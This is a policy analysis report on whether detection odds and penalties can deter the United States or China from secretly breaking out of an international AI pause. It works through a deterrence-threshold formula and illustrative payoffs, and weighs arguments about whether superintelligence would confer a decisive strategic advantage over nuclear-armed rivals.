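# Can penalties deter states from cheating on an AI agreement when the prize is decisive strategic advantage?

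## What would it take to deter a state from cheating on an AI agreement?

An international agreement on advanced AI would commit its members to limit how capable their most powerful systems become, or how quickly they build them. Rival states have accepted similar limits before, on strategic nuclear arms and on chemicals that deplete the ozone layer. AI may be a harder case because a state could gain so much by cheating. If the first country to build a sufficiently capable system could dominate the rest, every member has a reason to exceed the limits in secret while the others comply, and knows that the others do too.

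According to deterrence theory, which studies how threats and obstacles discourage an act, a state keeps its promise when the chance of being caught cheating, multiplied by the loss if caught, exceeds the expected gain. The economist Gary Becker applied the same reasoning to crime in 1968. Applying it to AI requires some idea of the agreement's terms and what a cheater would hope to gain.

### A pause between two rivals

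One detailed proposal is Plan A, released in the summer of 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a research group headed by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. The group's forecast from the year before ended in human extinction, and Plan A is its recommendation for avoiding that. Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as essentially an arms control deal in which the United States and China jointly regulate frontier AI, so that each can take its time over safety without fearing that the other will cut corners and race ahead.

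*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model of a deal in which two countries agree in 2029 not to race towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. They pause frontier development in 2035, when the best systems match top human experts, and restart it in 2040. During the pause, each side declares its compute (its chips and the data centres and electricity that run them). Inspectors count the chips and audit the data centres. Developers may train new models only in audited clusters, and they open their research to view.

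*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a different limit, a cap on the amount of computation in a training run. A coalition, again led by Washington and Beijing, would set the cap and track AI chips to enforce it. The agreement calls for verification because the parties do not trust one another, which is also why Plan A has inspectors. How well verification would work is still uncertain. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (2026), Shih, Song and other Chinese and Western researchers judge that some of the available mechanisms are more mature than others and that practical arrangements will need more research and testing.

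No agreement of this kind exists in December 2026, though the idea has begun to enter political debate. In late July, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to "pace the frontier". Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, take the phrase to mean controlling when AI above a given capability level arrives. In September, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, also called for the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. The next day, President Trump said "whoever wins AI wins", according to *Trump downplays AI curbs as US races China for tech lead* (2026), a report by ChinaTechNews.

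Official talks have moved more slowly. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that the two governments had held their first AI dialogue by 24 September. That same day, Trump said he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position (Naharnet, *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails*, 2026). His summit with Xi Jinping on 25 September produced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, expected to meet by November. Reports differ on whether the two sides agreed to a channel for reporting AI incidents. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) treated it as settled, while *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) reported only an intention to discuss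 one.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, and Xi called for AI to remain under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). A day later Trump said that the two had agreed to do some "joint guardrails", and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent added that humans should stay involved in military decisions. The blogger jacquesthibs collected both remarks and found little further detail in China's record of the meeting (*Trump on superintelligence*, 2026). Neither government has explained how the military commitment would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Even a firm rule about military decisions would leave both countries free to train stronger systems. Before the September summit, Campbell judged that a sweeping agreement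 to slow AI was unlikely but narrower cooperation was possible (*The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, 2026), and nothing since has contradicted that judgement.

### The prize, and two ways to protect it

A signatory would be tempted to cheat by the prospect of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one state to impose its preferred outcomes on all others and keep that position. Having the best model for six months is decisive only if a country can use that time to gain military or economic control that its rivals cannot later undo. An essay in Lawfare describes the possible reward as "absolute, unassailable military dominance" and warns that the runner-up could face annihilation if war came. The essay argues against racing, but a leader could read the same description as a reason to race. Deterrence depends more on what leaders believe about the prize than on what it would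 turn out to be, because they have to decide whether to cheat before they can find out.

In a breakout, one party to an agreement secretly advances its AI while its rival complies. Under Plan A, one government might continue training models after 2035 in a hidden data centre with undeclared chips, while the other keeps its programme frozen.

Deterrence by punishment discourages a breakout by threatening penalties afterwards, such as trade sanctions. Deterrence by denial discourages it by making success unlikely. For example, inspectors might find the hidden site early enough for the rival to restart its own programme and keep the cheater's head start from growing into dominance. Some responses do both, such as bombing the cheater's data centre, which destroys the means of the breakout and inflicts a heavy loss.

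### What each course is worth

Comparing cheating with compliance requires a number for how well a state expects to do under each. The units are arbitrary, so multiplying every number below by ten would not change the conclusions.

| Symbol | Name | Meaning | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | Compliance value | What a state expects if both sides keep the agreement | 2.5 |
| T | Breakout value | What a cheating state expects if its rival does not respond in time, counting the chance that the programme fails or ends in catastrophe | 3.2 |
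| R | Open-race value | What a state expects if the agreement has collapsed and both sides race openly | 1.0 |
| S | Waiting value | What a state expects if it keeps complying while its rival advances | 0.6 |
| F | Added penalty | Any cost that others impose on a detected cheater beyond the return to open racing | 0 |

Gan offers the values of C, T, R and S as an illustration. They rest on assumptions about the worth of survival and of strategic control, the cost of development and the risk of catastrophe. Gan says there is no evidence to guide the figures for survival and control. Gan's model has no added penalty, so F starts at zero.

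The order of the four payoffs matters more than their exact size. Because T > C > R > S, the states face a prisoner's dilemma. A state whose rival complies gets 2.5 by complying too and 3.2 by breaking out. If the rival is racing, the state gets 0.6 by waiting and 1.0 by joining the race. Without monitoring, each state does better to advance, whatever the other does. Both end up with 1.0, although both would prefer the 2.5 from mutual restraint.

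### The deterrence threshold

Monitoring changes the comparison because a cheater may be caught before it gains the breakout value. Let p be the timely detection probability, the chance that others discover the cheating early enough to deny the cheater its advantage.

Take again a state whose rival is complying. If it complies as well, it expects C. If it cheats, there is a probability p that the rival finds out in time. The agreement then collapses into open racing, an outcome known as reversion, and the cheater is left with R minus any added penalty F. There is a probability of 1 − p that no response comes in time, and then the cheater gets T. Weighting each outcome by its probability gives the expected value of cheating:

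p(R − F) + (1 − p)T

The state is indifferent when cheating and complying are worth the same:

C = p(R − F) + (1 − p)T

Multiplying out the last term and gathering everything that contains p gives:

C = T − p(T − R + F)

Rearranging puts the chance and cost of detection on one side and the gain from cheating on the other:

p(T − R + F) = T − C

This is the rule of deterrence theory again. On the left stands the probability of timely detection times everything that a cheater loses by it, and on the right stands what a successful breakout adds to compliance. Dividing by the bracket gives the deterrence threshold:

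**p\* = (T − C) / (T − R + F)**

If the timely detection probability is above p\*, compliance is worth more. Below p\*, cheating is.

With the illustrative values, a successful breakout gains the state 3.2 − 2.5 = 0.7 over compliance. Timely detection takes away 3.2 − 1.0 + 0 = 2.2. The threshold detection probability is therefore 0.7 / 2.2, or about 32 percent. At a detection probability of 20 percent, cheating would have an expected value of 2.76, compared with 2.5 for compliance. At 50 percent, the expected value of cheating would fall to 2.1.

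At a 32 percent chance of timely detection, a breakout stops being a good bet, but a state that tried one anyway would still succeed 68 percent of the time, as Gan notes. A government that wants protection against a rival who miscalculates or takes the bet anyway has to set a stricter standard. To hold the chance of a successful breakout to one in ten, it would need a 90 percent chance of timely detection.

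The formula also shows how much denial depends on failure leaving the cheater worse off than complying would. If timely detection merely put everyone back where the agreement had left them, a cheater who failed would still receive C. The loss from detection would then be T − C, the same as the gain from success, and the threshold would be 100 percent because a state would have nothing to lose by trying. In Gan's example the threshold is far lower because a failed breakout leads to a race that is costlier and more dangerous than the pause, which reduces the cheater's payoff from 2.5 to 1.0. An added penalty would lower the threshold further.

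### Why detection has to come in time

A state that breaks out of an agreement can end up better off than if it had complied, even if inspectors expose it. Whether it does depends on the response window, the time between the start of a breakout and the point after which a response no longer helps. In that time, inspectors must detect the breakout, and the injured state must judge the evidence, decide what to do and restart its own programme. Nuclear arms control drew the same distinctions. A 1989 US government assessment of the START treaty, which Gan cites, distinguished between collecting information, judging whether cheating mattered strategically and having countermeasures ready in time.

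Inspectors can be very likely to detect a breakout eventually but unlikely to detect it in time. In Gan's example, the window at the start of the pause lasts 12 months, and monitoring that takes an average of 31 months to find a breakout meets the 32 percent threshold. If inspectors kept up the same effort for the five years of Plan A's pause, they would find about 85 percent of breakouts that began on the first day. The inspectorate could truthfully publish the 85 percent figure, but a government planning to cheat would care about the 32 percent chance of being caught within the window.

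A fixed deadline for inspectors does not solve the problem either. Gan describes a state that breaks out a year into the pause and draws level with its frozen rival 8.6 months later. Inspectors who discovered this after ten months would meet a one-year deadline but still be too late. By then the cheater may have gained the breakout value, and its advantage may already protect it from the governments that promised to punish it. So p cannot be the probability that cheating is eventually detected.

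### Assumptions behind the formula

The calculation is simple, but its inputs are hard to estimate, and nobody has measured the size of the prize. In the example, compliance is worth 1.5 more than an open race, and a successful breakout is worth 0.7 more than compliance. That 0.7 is a modest premium for dominance over every other state, and a larger T would raise the threshold.

The calculation also assumes that a penalty will follow detection. Reversion is credible under Gan's numbers, because a state that discovers its rival's breakout gets 1.0 by restarting its own programme and 0.6 by waiting. Sanctions or force are less certain, because they also harm the states that use them. A leader who doubts that those states will carry out the threat will estimate F at well below its announced size.

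The formula also leaves out attitudes to risk. It treats a guaranteed payoff of 2.5 as equal to a gamble that averages 2.5. A cautious leader might turn down the gamble even if the probability of detection were somewhat below 32 percent, while one drawn to a great prize might accept it even if the probability were well above that. The formula gives a reward next year the same weight as a penalty in ten years, but a leader who expects to be out of office by then may care less about the penalty. Gan acknowledges that discounting the future would weaken the penalty for cheating that is discovered late, so deterrence would need more monitoring.

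The derivation also assumed that the state believes its rival is complying, and so is choosing between a safe C and a gamble on T. If its leaders suspect that the rival has already broken out, they are choosing between waiting, worth 0.6, and an open race, worth 1.0. On these numbers, they would rather race.

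## How large is the prize, and how sure could a cheater be of winning it?

In the worked example, a breakout that nobody stops in time is worth 3.2, and the 32 percent threshold depends on that guess. If the breakout were worth 10, the threshold would be 83 percent. If it were worth less than the 2.5 from compliance, no state would need deterring. Deterrence therefore depends heavily on how likely a cheater would be to gain sole possession of the most advanced AI, and on whether that would let it dominate other countries.

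### The case for dominance

The best-known argument that the prize would be decisive comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang. The paper describes two degrees of supremacy. A state with "subnuclear dominance" overpowers its rivals but leaves their nuclear arsenals intact, while a state with a "strategic monopoly" can neutralise those arsenals as well. Superintelligence might, for example, enable it to track submarines, find mobile missile launchers or design a shield against the remaining missiles. The paper compares the winner's superiority to that of the Conquistadors.

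*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a paper by Delaney from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, gives a clearer account of how a country could use artificial superintelligence (ASI) to gain a decisive advantage. In this scenario, one country starts with a small lead and automates AI research, so that each generation of systems helps build the next. The lead grows quickly because chips and algorithms still have much room to improve. The leader then uses its AI to interfere with its rivals' projects so that they can't catch up. It builds an economic and industrial advantage, and eventually a military one that may include entirely new weapons.

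Delaney adds that reaching superintelligence a week before a rival would not automatically let a country rule the world, because dominance depends on the gap between their capabilities. A cheater would therefore have to widen its lead and keep it until it had something its rivals could not withstand.

Even then, the winner might suffer heavy losses when using its power. Delaney distinguishes a decisive advantage, with which a state is almost certain to get its way, from an overwhelming one, with which it gets its way with almost no harm to itself. A country with only a decisive advantage could be sure of defeating a nuclear rival and still lose some of its cities, which would make world domination much less attractive to most governments.

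### Would nuclear weapons still protect the loser?

James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford University, argues that the route fails at its military step. His chapter appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND Corporation collection. Before nuclear weapons, a state generally had to defeat an enemy's forces before it could destroy the enemy's cities. A nuclear-armed state can now destroy those cities without winning a battle, even if it is losing the war.

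Fearon gives the example of North Korea, which has 7 percent of the United States' population and a minuscule economy by comparison, yet is quite secure against invasion because of its nuclear forces. The United States has thousands more warheads, but they have not enabled it to make the Kim regime give up its weapons. If wealth and conventional strength on the present scale cannot coerce North Korea, Fearon sees little reason to think that AI-driven growth would let the United States or China coerce the other over its vital interests.

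He compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the outcome. A confrontation between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. A government fighting for its survival will usually bid higher than one that wants to expand its influence. A country that relied on better AI to demand its rival's submission would still have to bid against that rival.

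To escape nuclear retaliation, the leader would have to destroy the rival's nuclear weapons before they could be used or intercept practically all of them afterwards. A disarming strike would need to hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stores at about the same time. Thousands of things would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the operation under real conditions. Fearon doubts that even a superintelligent system could reliably estimate the chance of success, and the defender could make the problem harder with decoys. A cyberattack might disrupt the rival's command network, but probably only temporarily, and rivals can disconnect their most important systems from outside networks.

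Fearon thinks missile defence looks no easier. Missiles can change course unpredictably, and an attacker can add enough decoys to overwhelm the defender's sensors. If a shield became nearly perfect, the other side could smuggle bombs in, much as traffickers smuggle drugs. Fearon also credits Andrew Lim with the idea that, if the oceans became transparent, the United States, Russia and China could move missile submarines into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where enemy submarine hunters could not follow.

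One reply is that people cannot predict what something far cleverer than themselves would invent. Fearon asks how anyone can usefully define a superintelligence that, by hypothesis, they cannot conceive of. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, respond that a threat is not improbable just because it is hard to conceive of. They suggest that humans guessing whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them.

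The reply is somewhat persuasive, and Fearon admits that he would have no answer to an AI that could control the minds of a country's commanders. But several of the obstacles he describes come more from a lack of information than from a lack of intelligence. If a general chooses between routes by tossing a coin in private, an attacker can't know the result beforehand, however intelligent its AI is. An attacker that failed to find one submarine could lose several cities. Deterrence can work even if a disarming strike is possible, as long as no sensible leader could be confident that the strike would succeed.

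His countermeasures depend more on having enough time. Submarines are already on patrol, but a country would need some warning to move them into lakes or hide bombs abroad, and a secret breakout could deprive it of that warning. The attacker would also need time, because after it had designed an interceptor or a drone swarm, factories would have to produce the hardware and soldiers would have to learn to use it. Large-scale production would also be harder to hide than research in a single data centre.

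Fearon's argument does not rule out dominance below the nuclear level. Nuclear threats are believable when a country's survival is at stake, but much less so over a distant island or a trade dispute. He accepts that the first country to exploit AI on the battlefield might seize territory that a nuclear rival considers marginal, or defeat a state without nuclear weapons. He also thinks better targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. These gains would be large but would fall short of a decisive strategic advantage over every other state.

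Even analysts who plan for the dominance scenario regard nuclear retaliation as a severe obstacle. Delaney thinks an attempt to block missile launchers with tiny AI-powered drones would probably leave dozens of warheads ready to fire. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider it unclear whether a decisive strategic advantage is possible at all, because the winner would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to a level it could bear. Present evidence favors Fearon's view of what AI could do to a well-armed nuclear power, at least while that power has time to react.

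### Staying far enough ahead

Even leaving nuclear weapons aside, a technological lead may not be decisive. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, examine what a country would gain by being first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. They suggest that progress may be more continuous than people who favour racing tend to imagine, with no level of capability that beats everything below it. A country whose AI had reached level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but have no decisive advantage over one at level 29.

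Getting 15 levels ahead could be difficult. Each advance at the frontier may require more computing power and data than the last, while followers can take shortcuts. These include distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on a better model's answers, and theft. The two philosophers put leading AI companies at level two or three on a common five-level scale of cybersecurity, where only level five would keep out a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. A rival that steals the model itself, and has the skill and chips to run it, can very quickly eliminate a long lead.

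They also doubt that a country could turn better AI into military power quickly. Earlier general-purpose technologies took a long time to change the balance between armies, and military strength may still depend on large numbers of drones and other weapons. If robotics keeps developing more slowly than software, a country could have excellent designs but too few machines to build them. Meanwhile, its rivals might sabotage its data centres, or it might lose control of the AI.

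Because of these doubts, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum revise their version of the prisoner's dilemma. They lower the payoff from 4 to 3 for racing while the other side holds back, making it the same as the payoff for mutual restraint. In this report's terms, T now equals C. The numerator of the deterrence threshold is T − C, so the threshold falls to zero, and a state would gain nothing by cheating even without inspections.

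That result depends on a modest cut in a number they chose for illustration, and they warn readers to rely only on the order of the payoffs. They also accept that none of their doubts is conclusive. AI might strengthen the leader's own cybersecurity, and a series of better algorithms might put it far ahead of its rivals. A secret programme would have some advantages over the open race they describe, because rivals are less likely to copy or sabotage a project they do not know about. But it would probably have fewer chips, since a large data centre is hard to hide.

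### What a breakout is worth after the odds

The breakout value therefore combines the size of the prize with several separate chances of missing it. Suppose that a cheater whose rival does not respond in time must still pass three tests:

- its secret programme has to produce a much more capable AI;
- its lead has to last long enough to use;
- it has to be able to turn that lead into power over other states.

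Let q be the chance of passing all three, found by multiplying the chance of each, given that the cheater has passed the ones before it. Let V be the value of the dominance that follows. If the attempt falls short, assume the cheater ends up with R, the value of an open race. Then:

**T = qV + (1 − q)R**

It takes only a few assumptions to arrive at Gan's 3.2 this way. Say that dominance is worth 12, nearly five times as much as compliance. The programme has an 80 percent chance of success, the lead then has a 50 percent chance of lasting, and a lasting lead has a 50 percent chance of giving the cheater real power. None of these odds looks especially bad, yet together they leave it with a 20 percent chance of dominance:

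q = 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.2

T = (0.2 × 12) + (0.8 × 1.0) = 3.2

A prize worth 12 has shrunk to a gamble worth 3.2. The next table keeps the prize at 12 and changes only the odds.

| A leader's view of a breakout | Programme succeeds | Lead lasts | Lead becomes power | Chance of dominance (q) | Breakout value (T) | Deterrence threshold (p\*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative case | 80% | 50% | 50% | 20% | 3.2 | 32% |
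| Nuclear weapons will probably protect the rival | 80% | 50% | 25% | 10% | 2.1 | None needed |
| A lasting lead is sure to bring dominance | 80% | 50% | 100% | 40% | 5.4 | 66% |
| Confident at every stage | 90% | 90% | 90% | 73% | 9.0 | 81% |

Halving the chance of turning the lead into power makes cheating worth less than compliance, even without inspectors. With these payoffs, the two are worth the same when the chance of dominance is 13.6 percent. Whether Fearon's argument is right could therefore determine whether an agreement needs serious policing or both sides would keep it anyway.

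A larger prize would offset the lower chance of winning it. If a leader valued dominance at 24 rather than 12, a 10 percent chance of success would make the breakout worth 3.3, about as tempting as in the illustrative case. Nobody has a sound way to decide between 12 and 24, and some leaders may put the value of dominance far above both.

The result also depends on what happens when a breakout fails. The calculation gives every failure a value of 1.0. A cheater whose lead disappears may find itself in an open race. But one whose hidden programme produces nothing might close it down before anyone notices and keep the benefits of the agreement, having lost little except money, so poor odds would deter it less. If every failure ended that harmlessly, the fallback would be 2.5 instead of 1.0, the breakout would be worth 4.4, and the threshold would rise to 56 percent.

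Leaders are also unlikely to judge the three chances separately. A leader who expects AI to start improving itself very rapidly will probably also think that the programme can succeed, that rivals will never catch up and that new weapons will soon follow. That belief could move a government from the second row of the table to the last.

### What public leads show about secret ones

Researchers cannot measure a secret lead, but they track public ones. They often compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with the best closed models, which users can access only through the developer. The strongest open-weight models are mostly Chinese and the strongest closed ones mostly American, so the comparison gives a rough idea of how far China trails the United States.

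Leads are short by that measure. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of the research group's findings, put the average lag at about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. Epoch AI likens the 2026 gap to the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. That difference is noticeable but would hardly give a state a decisive strategic advantage. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found on 3 December that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the closed frontier and that Amazon's Ergo, an American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

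The gap is wider in cyberattack and defence, which would matter more to a military planner than general ability. In October, Epoch AI put the best open-weight model six to seven months behind on cyber tasks. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports a lag of four to seven months for slightly earlier models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

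The estimated lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compares models on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can prepare a model for questions they have already seen, so the longer estimate may be closer to the truth. Even ten months is little time to build a new generation of weapons and the factories to produce them. These figures suggest a fairly low chance that an ordinary lead would last until its owner could use it.

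A secret lead under an agreement like Plan A would be harder to close than a lead in the public race, where both sides keep developing AI. The honest party has stopped at the agreed limit, so the cheater's lead grows every month until someone notices. Followers in the public race can also study the leader's products, train models on their answers and hire people who worked on them. A hidden project releases nothing to copy, although spies might still steal from it.

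Published scores also give little information about models that developers keep private. The scores are dated by public release, which may come long after a model first worked, and a government could keep its best systems secret. If AI began to automate its own development, a country with a four-month lead might make several years' worth of progress at today's pace in that time, so a short lead in time could become a very large lead in capability. The 2026 figures come from a period when humans and AI develop new models together, so they can't be used to determine how quickly a lead would grow once AI did nearly all the work.

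Governments may not notice such a lead even when the evidence is fairly public. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) reports that senior officials from two American administrations said they were surprised when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. DeepSeek credited part of its success to better algorithms, which are much harder to see from outside than data centres. A state trying to hide its progress could also use disinformation to look further behind than it was.

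### Leaders will act on the odds they believe

Leaders have to act on what they believe about the prize, so an overestimate can undo deterrence. Suppose Fearon is right that a lasting lead has at most a 10 percent chance of bringing dominance. A leader who is certain that it would bring dominance would still value the gamble at 5.4. A 50 percent chance of timely detection is more than enough to deter cheating in the illustrative case, but deterring this leader would take 66 percent. The cheater would learn that its rival's submarines still worked only after the agreement had collapsed.

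Karl Mueller, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues' collection, makes a similar point about war. He argues that stability depends on what decision-makers believe the technology can do, regardless of what it can actually do. A government that fears losing its nuclear deterrent might attack first, even if the fear is technically unfounded. Rendall and colleagues agree that unjustified worries about a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis. Fearon thinks a premeditated nuclear strike on such grounds is unlikely because the risks are so obvious. Starting a secret AI programme would look much less dangerous, so a mistaken belief might be enough to prompt it.

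Nobody knows how widely leaders hold that belief. Delaney estimates a chance of about 70 percent that China would expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone developed superintelligence. That is one researcher's judgement of what Chinese leaders would think, and Delaney also reports that influential people in China are more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. A leader who considers superintelligence science fiction has little reason to break a treaty to build it. Trump has said that whoever wins AI wins, which suggests that he holds the belief, though he may have meant it as a slogan rather than an estimate.

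Patell and Guest note that a government might be unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether its rival is close to one, and whether that advantage would last. They expect the threat of a rival gaining such an advantage to become more prominent in national security thinking if AI keeps advancing, even if the technical question stays open. This could weaken an agreement signed while the leaders were still sceptical. Even if inspectors were as likely to catch a breakout as before, a few startling demonstrations of AI could make that likelihood too low to deter one.

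States can lower a rival's estimate of its chances before anyone cheats. Fearon recommends making nuclear forces more likely to survive a first strike. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to build AI infrastructure that can withstand attack and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons. If the rival can see these preparations, it will think a breakout is less likely to bring it power, and deterring one will take less monitoring. The preparations could backfire if they looked like the start of an arms race, a danger Fearon acknowledges. But they would work even against a breakout that inspectors missed.

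## Can any penalty be large enough to outweigh a chance at dominance?

Hardened data centres and well-hidden submarines make a breakout less likely to succeed, but a leader who values dominance highly enough might attempt one even when the odds are poor. Deterring that leader would take a threat of punishment, and some sceptics think no threat could be large enough. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, calls the hope for an international safety treaty "fanciful" in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He reasons that any government alarmed enough to sign one would also see that falling months behind could leave it behind permanently. He thinks breaking out would be too easy and the reward too tempting.

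In principle, a large enough penalty would make cheating a bad bet, as long as the cheater has some chance of being caught and the prize has a finite value. But that penalty may be larger than other countries could impose.

### How much detection a larger prize demands

The calculations in this section are original to this report and start from Gan's values for compliance (C = 2.5) and open racing (R = 1.0). In the first table, the added penalty is zero and only the breakout value changes.

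| Breakout value (T) | Gain from success (T − C) | Loss from timely detection (T − R) | Deterrence threshold (p\*) | Highest chance of escape that still deters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 32% | 68% |
| 10 | 7.5 | 9 | 83% | 17% |
| 25 | 22.5 | 24 | 94% | 6% |
| 100 | 97.5 | 99 | 98.5% | 1.5% |

A cheater caught in time loses 1.5, the difference in value between the agreement and an open race. That loss is fixed, while the gain from success grows with the prize. When the breakout is worth 100, the cheater risks 1.5 to win 97.5. The chance of timely detection needed to deter cheating therefore climbs towards 100 percent as the prize grows, without reaching it. Inspectors with an 85 percent chance of catching a breakout in time would deter a state that valued it at 10 but not one that valued it at 25.

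We can only guess how far up the table a real government might sit. In *Part III* of their series on AI chips that could prove how their owners use them, Aarne and Petrie (2025) set the value of mutual compliance at 1 and estimate the value of winning the race relative to that. They suggest winning would be worth somewhere between 2 and 10 if states valued extra territory and resources in direct proportion to their size, but little more than 1 if states cared mostly about keeping what they have. They settle on 1.5 as a reasonable middle.

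Aarne and Petrie's conclusions depend heavily on how large they assume the prize is. They assume at least a 10 percent chance that an uncontrolled race ends in catastrophe. With a prize of 1.5, an agreement then holds as long as the first state to defect has less than a 74 percent chance of winning. The limit falls to 56 percent with a prize of 2, and it would be 11 percent with a prize of 10. They expect the first defector to have roughly a 50 percent chance of winning even if its rival finds out quickly, so in their model a prize of 10 would tempt a state to defect however good the inspectors were.

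By this standard, a breakout value of 100 is extreme. It is 40 times the value of compliance, even after accounting for the chance of failure. At the 20 percent chance of dominance used earlier, a leader would have to value dominance itself at 496, nearly 200 times as much as compliance. Territory and resources could hardly be worth that much. But Aschenbrenner writes that the survival of the free world is at stake, and a Chinese leader might think the same of the Communist Party. A leader who believes that losing means the end of their political system may accept almost any penalty to win.

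The table also keeps the values of compliance and open racing fixed at 2.5 and 1.0, although both would be higher if each side expected to keep a share of the larger prize. This makes the table a severe test of deterrence and a useful one for examining what a penalty could add.

### The size of the missing penalty

If inspectors can't reach the threshold, an added penalty has to make up the difference. Solving the deterrence rule for F gives the smallest penalty that leaves a state indifferent between cheating and complying:

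**F = (T − C) / p − (T − R)**

This assumes that timely detection takes the prize away. If the discovery comes too late for that, the cheater keeps the breakout value of 100 and pays the penalty out of it. Let d be the chance that others discover the cheating at any point, however late. Cheating is then worth T − dF, and deterrence requires:

**F = (T − C) / d**

The next table applies both formulas to a breakout worth 100.

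| Chance of detection | Penalty needed if detection takes the prize away | Penalty needed if the cheater keeps the prize |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 876 | 975 |
| 50% | 96 | 195 |
| 90% | 9.3 | 108 |
| 99% | None | 98.5 |

A penalty of 9.3 is about six times the 1.5 that a state loses when the agreement collapses, and a penalty of 876 is nearly 600 times that loss.

Timely detection denies the cheater a prize worth 99, so the two columns differ by that amount in every row except the last, where detection alone is more than enough to deter cheating. With a 90 percent chance of detection, a cheater who is caught has to lose about 108 in total for deterrence to work. The lost prize accounts for 99 of that and the penalty for only 9.3. So when inspectors usually arrive in time, most of the deterrence comes from denying the prize. When they have only a 10 percent chance of arriving in time, the required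 loss rises to 975, and the lost prize makes up only about a tenth of it.

The sceptic's intuition comes more naturally from the second column, which is also how economists usually model crime. Polinsky and Shavell's survey, *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (2005), describes an offender who compares the gain from an act with the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. One of its examples is someone who takes food from a cabin in the wilderness. The food is gone by the time anyone catches the thief, so the fine has to outweigh the whole gain. Stigler's *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (1974) reproduces a formula of Becker's in which the offender likewise has the money from the crime whether or not the police make an arrest.

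A government whose hidden data centre comes to light after three months is more like a burglar whom the police interrupt before the safe is open. It has spent money and lost the agreement, but it has not gained dominance. The penalty does not need to match the prize, because it only has to cover the gain that detection leaves intact. A rearranged version of the first formula makes this visible:

**F = (1 − p) / p × (T − C) − (C − R)**

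The fraction at the front is the odds of escaping timely detection. If inspectors catch nine breakouts in ten, those odds are one to nine, so a cheater who is caught must lose at least a ninth of the 97.5 gain, or 10.8, to be deterred. The collapse of the agreement accounts for 1.5 of that loss, and the penalty must supply the other 9.3. If the odds of escape were one to 99, the collapse alone would be enough to deter cheating.

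This is a good answer to the claim that a penalty must be as large as the prize, but governments may not be able to achieve 9.3 either.

### States can lose only what they have

Raising a fine beyond what the offender can pay adds no deterrence. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause an accident and owe $100,000. That person will treat the $100,000 debt like a debt of $30,000, because someone else would bear the rest of the loss. Similarly, a power company with assets of $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of damage, because the company could never lose more than $100 million.

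A state that risks everyone's security for a chance at dominance is in the company's position. Its "assets" are whatever its government values and others could take away, including trade, territory, weapons and its hold on power. These are worth a great deal, but once a threat is large enough to destroy the country, making it larger adds no deterrence.

In Gan's example, this ceiling is 1.8, less than a fifth of the 9.3 that deterrence requires. Each country in an open race has a 60 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe. If it does, it gets survival, worth 1, and half of the strategic control at stake, a share worth 2. The expected value is 0.6 × 3 = 1.8, and subtracting development costs of 0.8 gives the open-race value of 1.0. Other states could take away the full 1.8 only by ruining the cheater completely.

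A penalty at this ceiling would still help a great deal against a small prize. If the breakout were worth 3.2, the penalty would cut the deterrence threshold from 32 to 17.5 percent. If it were worth 10, the threshold would fall from 83 to 69 percent. For a leader who valued it at 100, even the threat of national ruin would lower the threshold only from 98.5 to 96.7 percent.

In practice, the largest penalty states could impose is even smaller. Nuclear-armed states are hard to coerce, as Fearon argues, and a punishment that destroyed an economy the size of China's or America's would severely damage the countries that imposed it.

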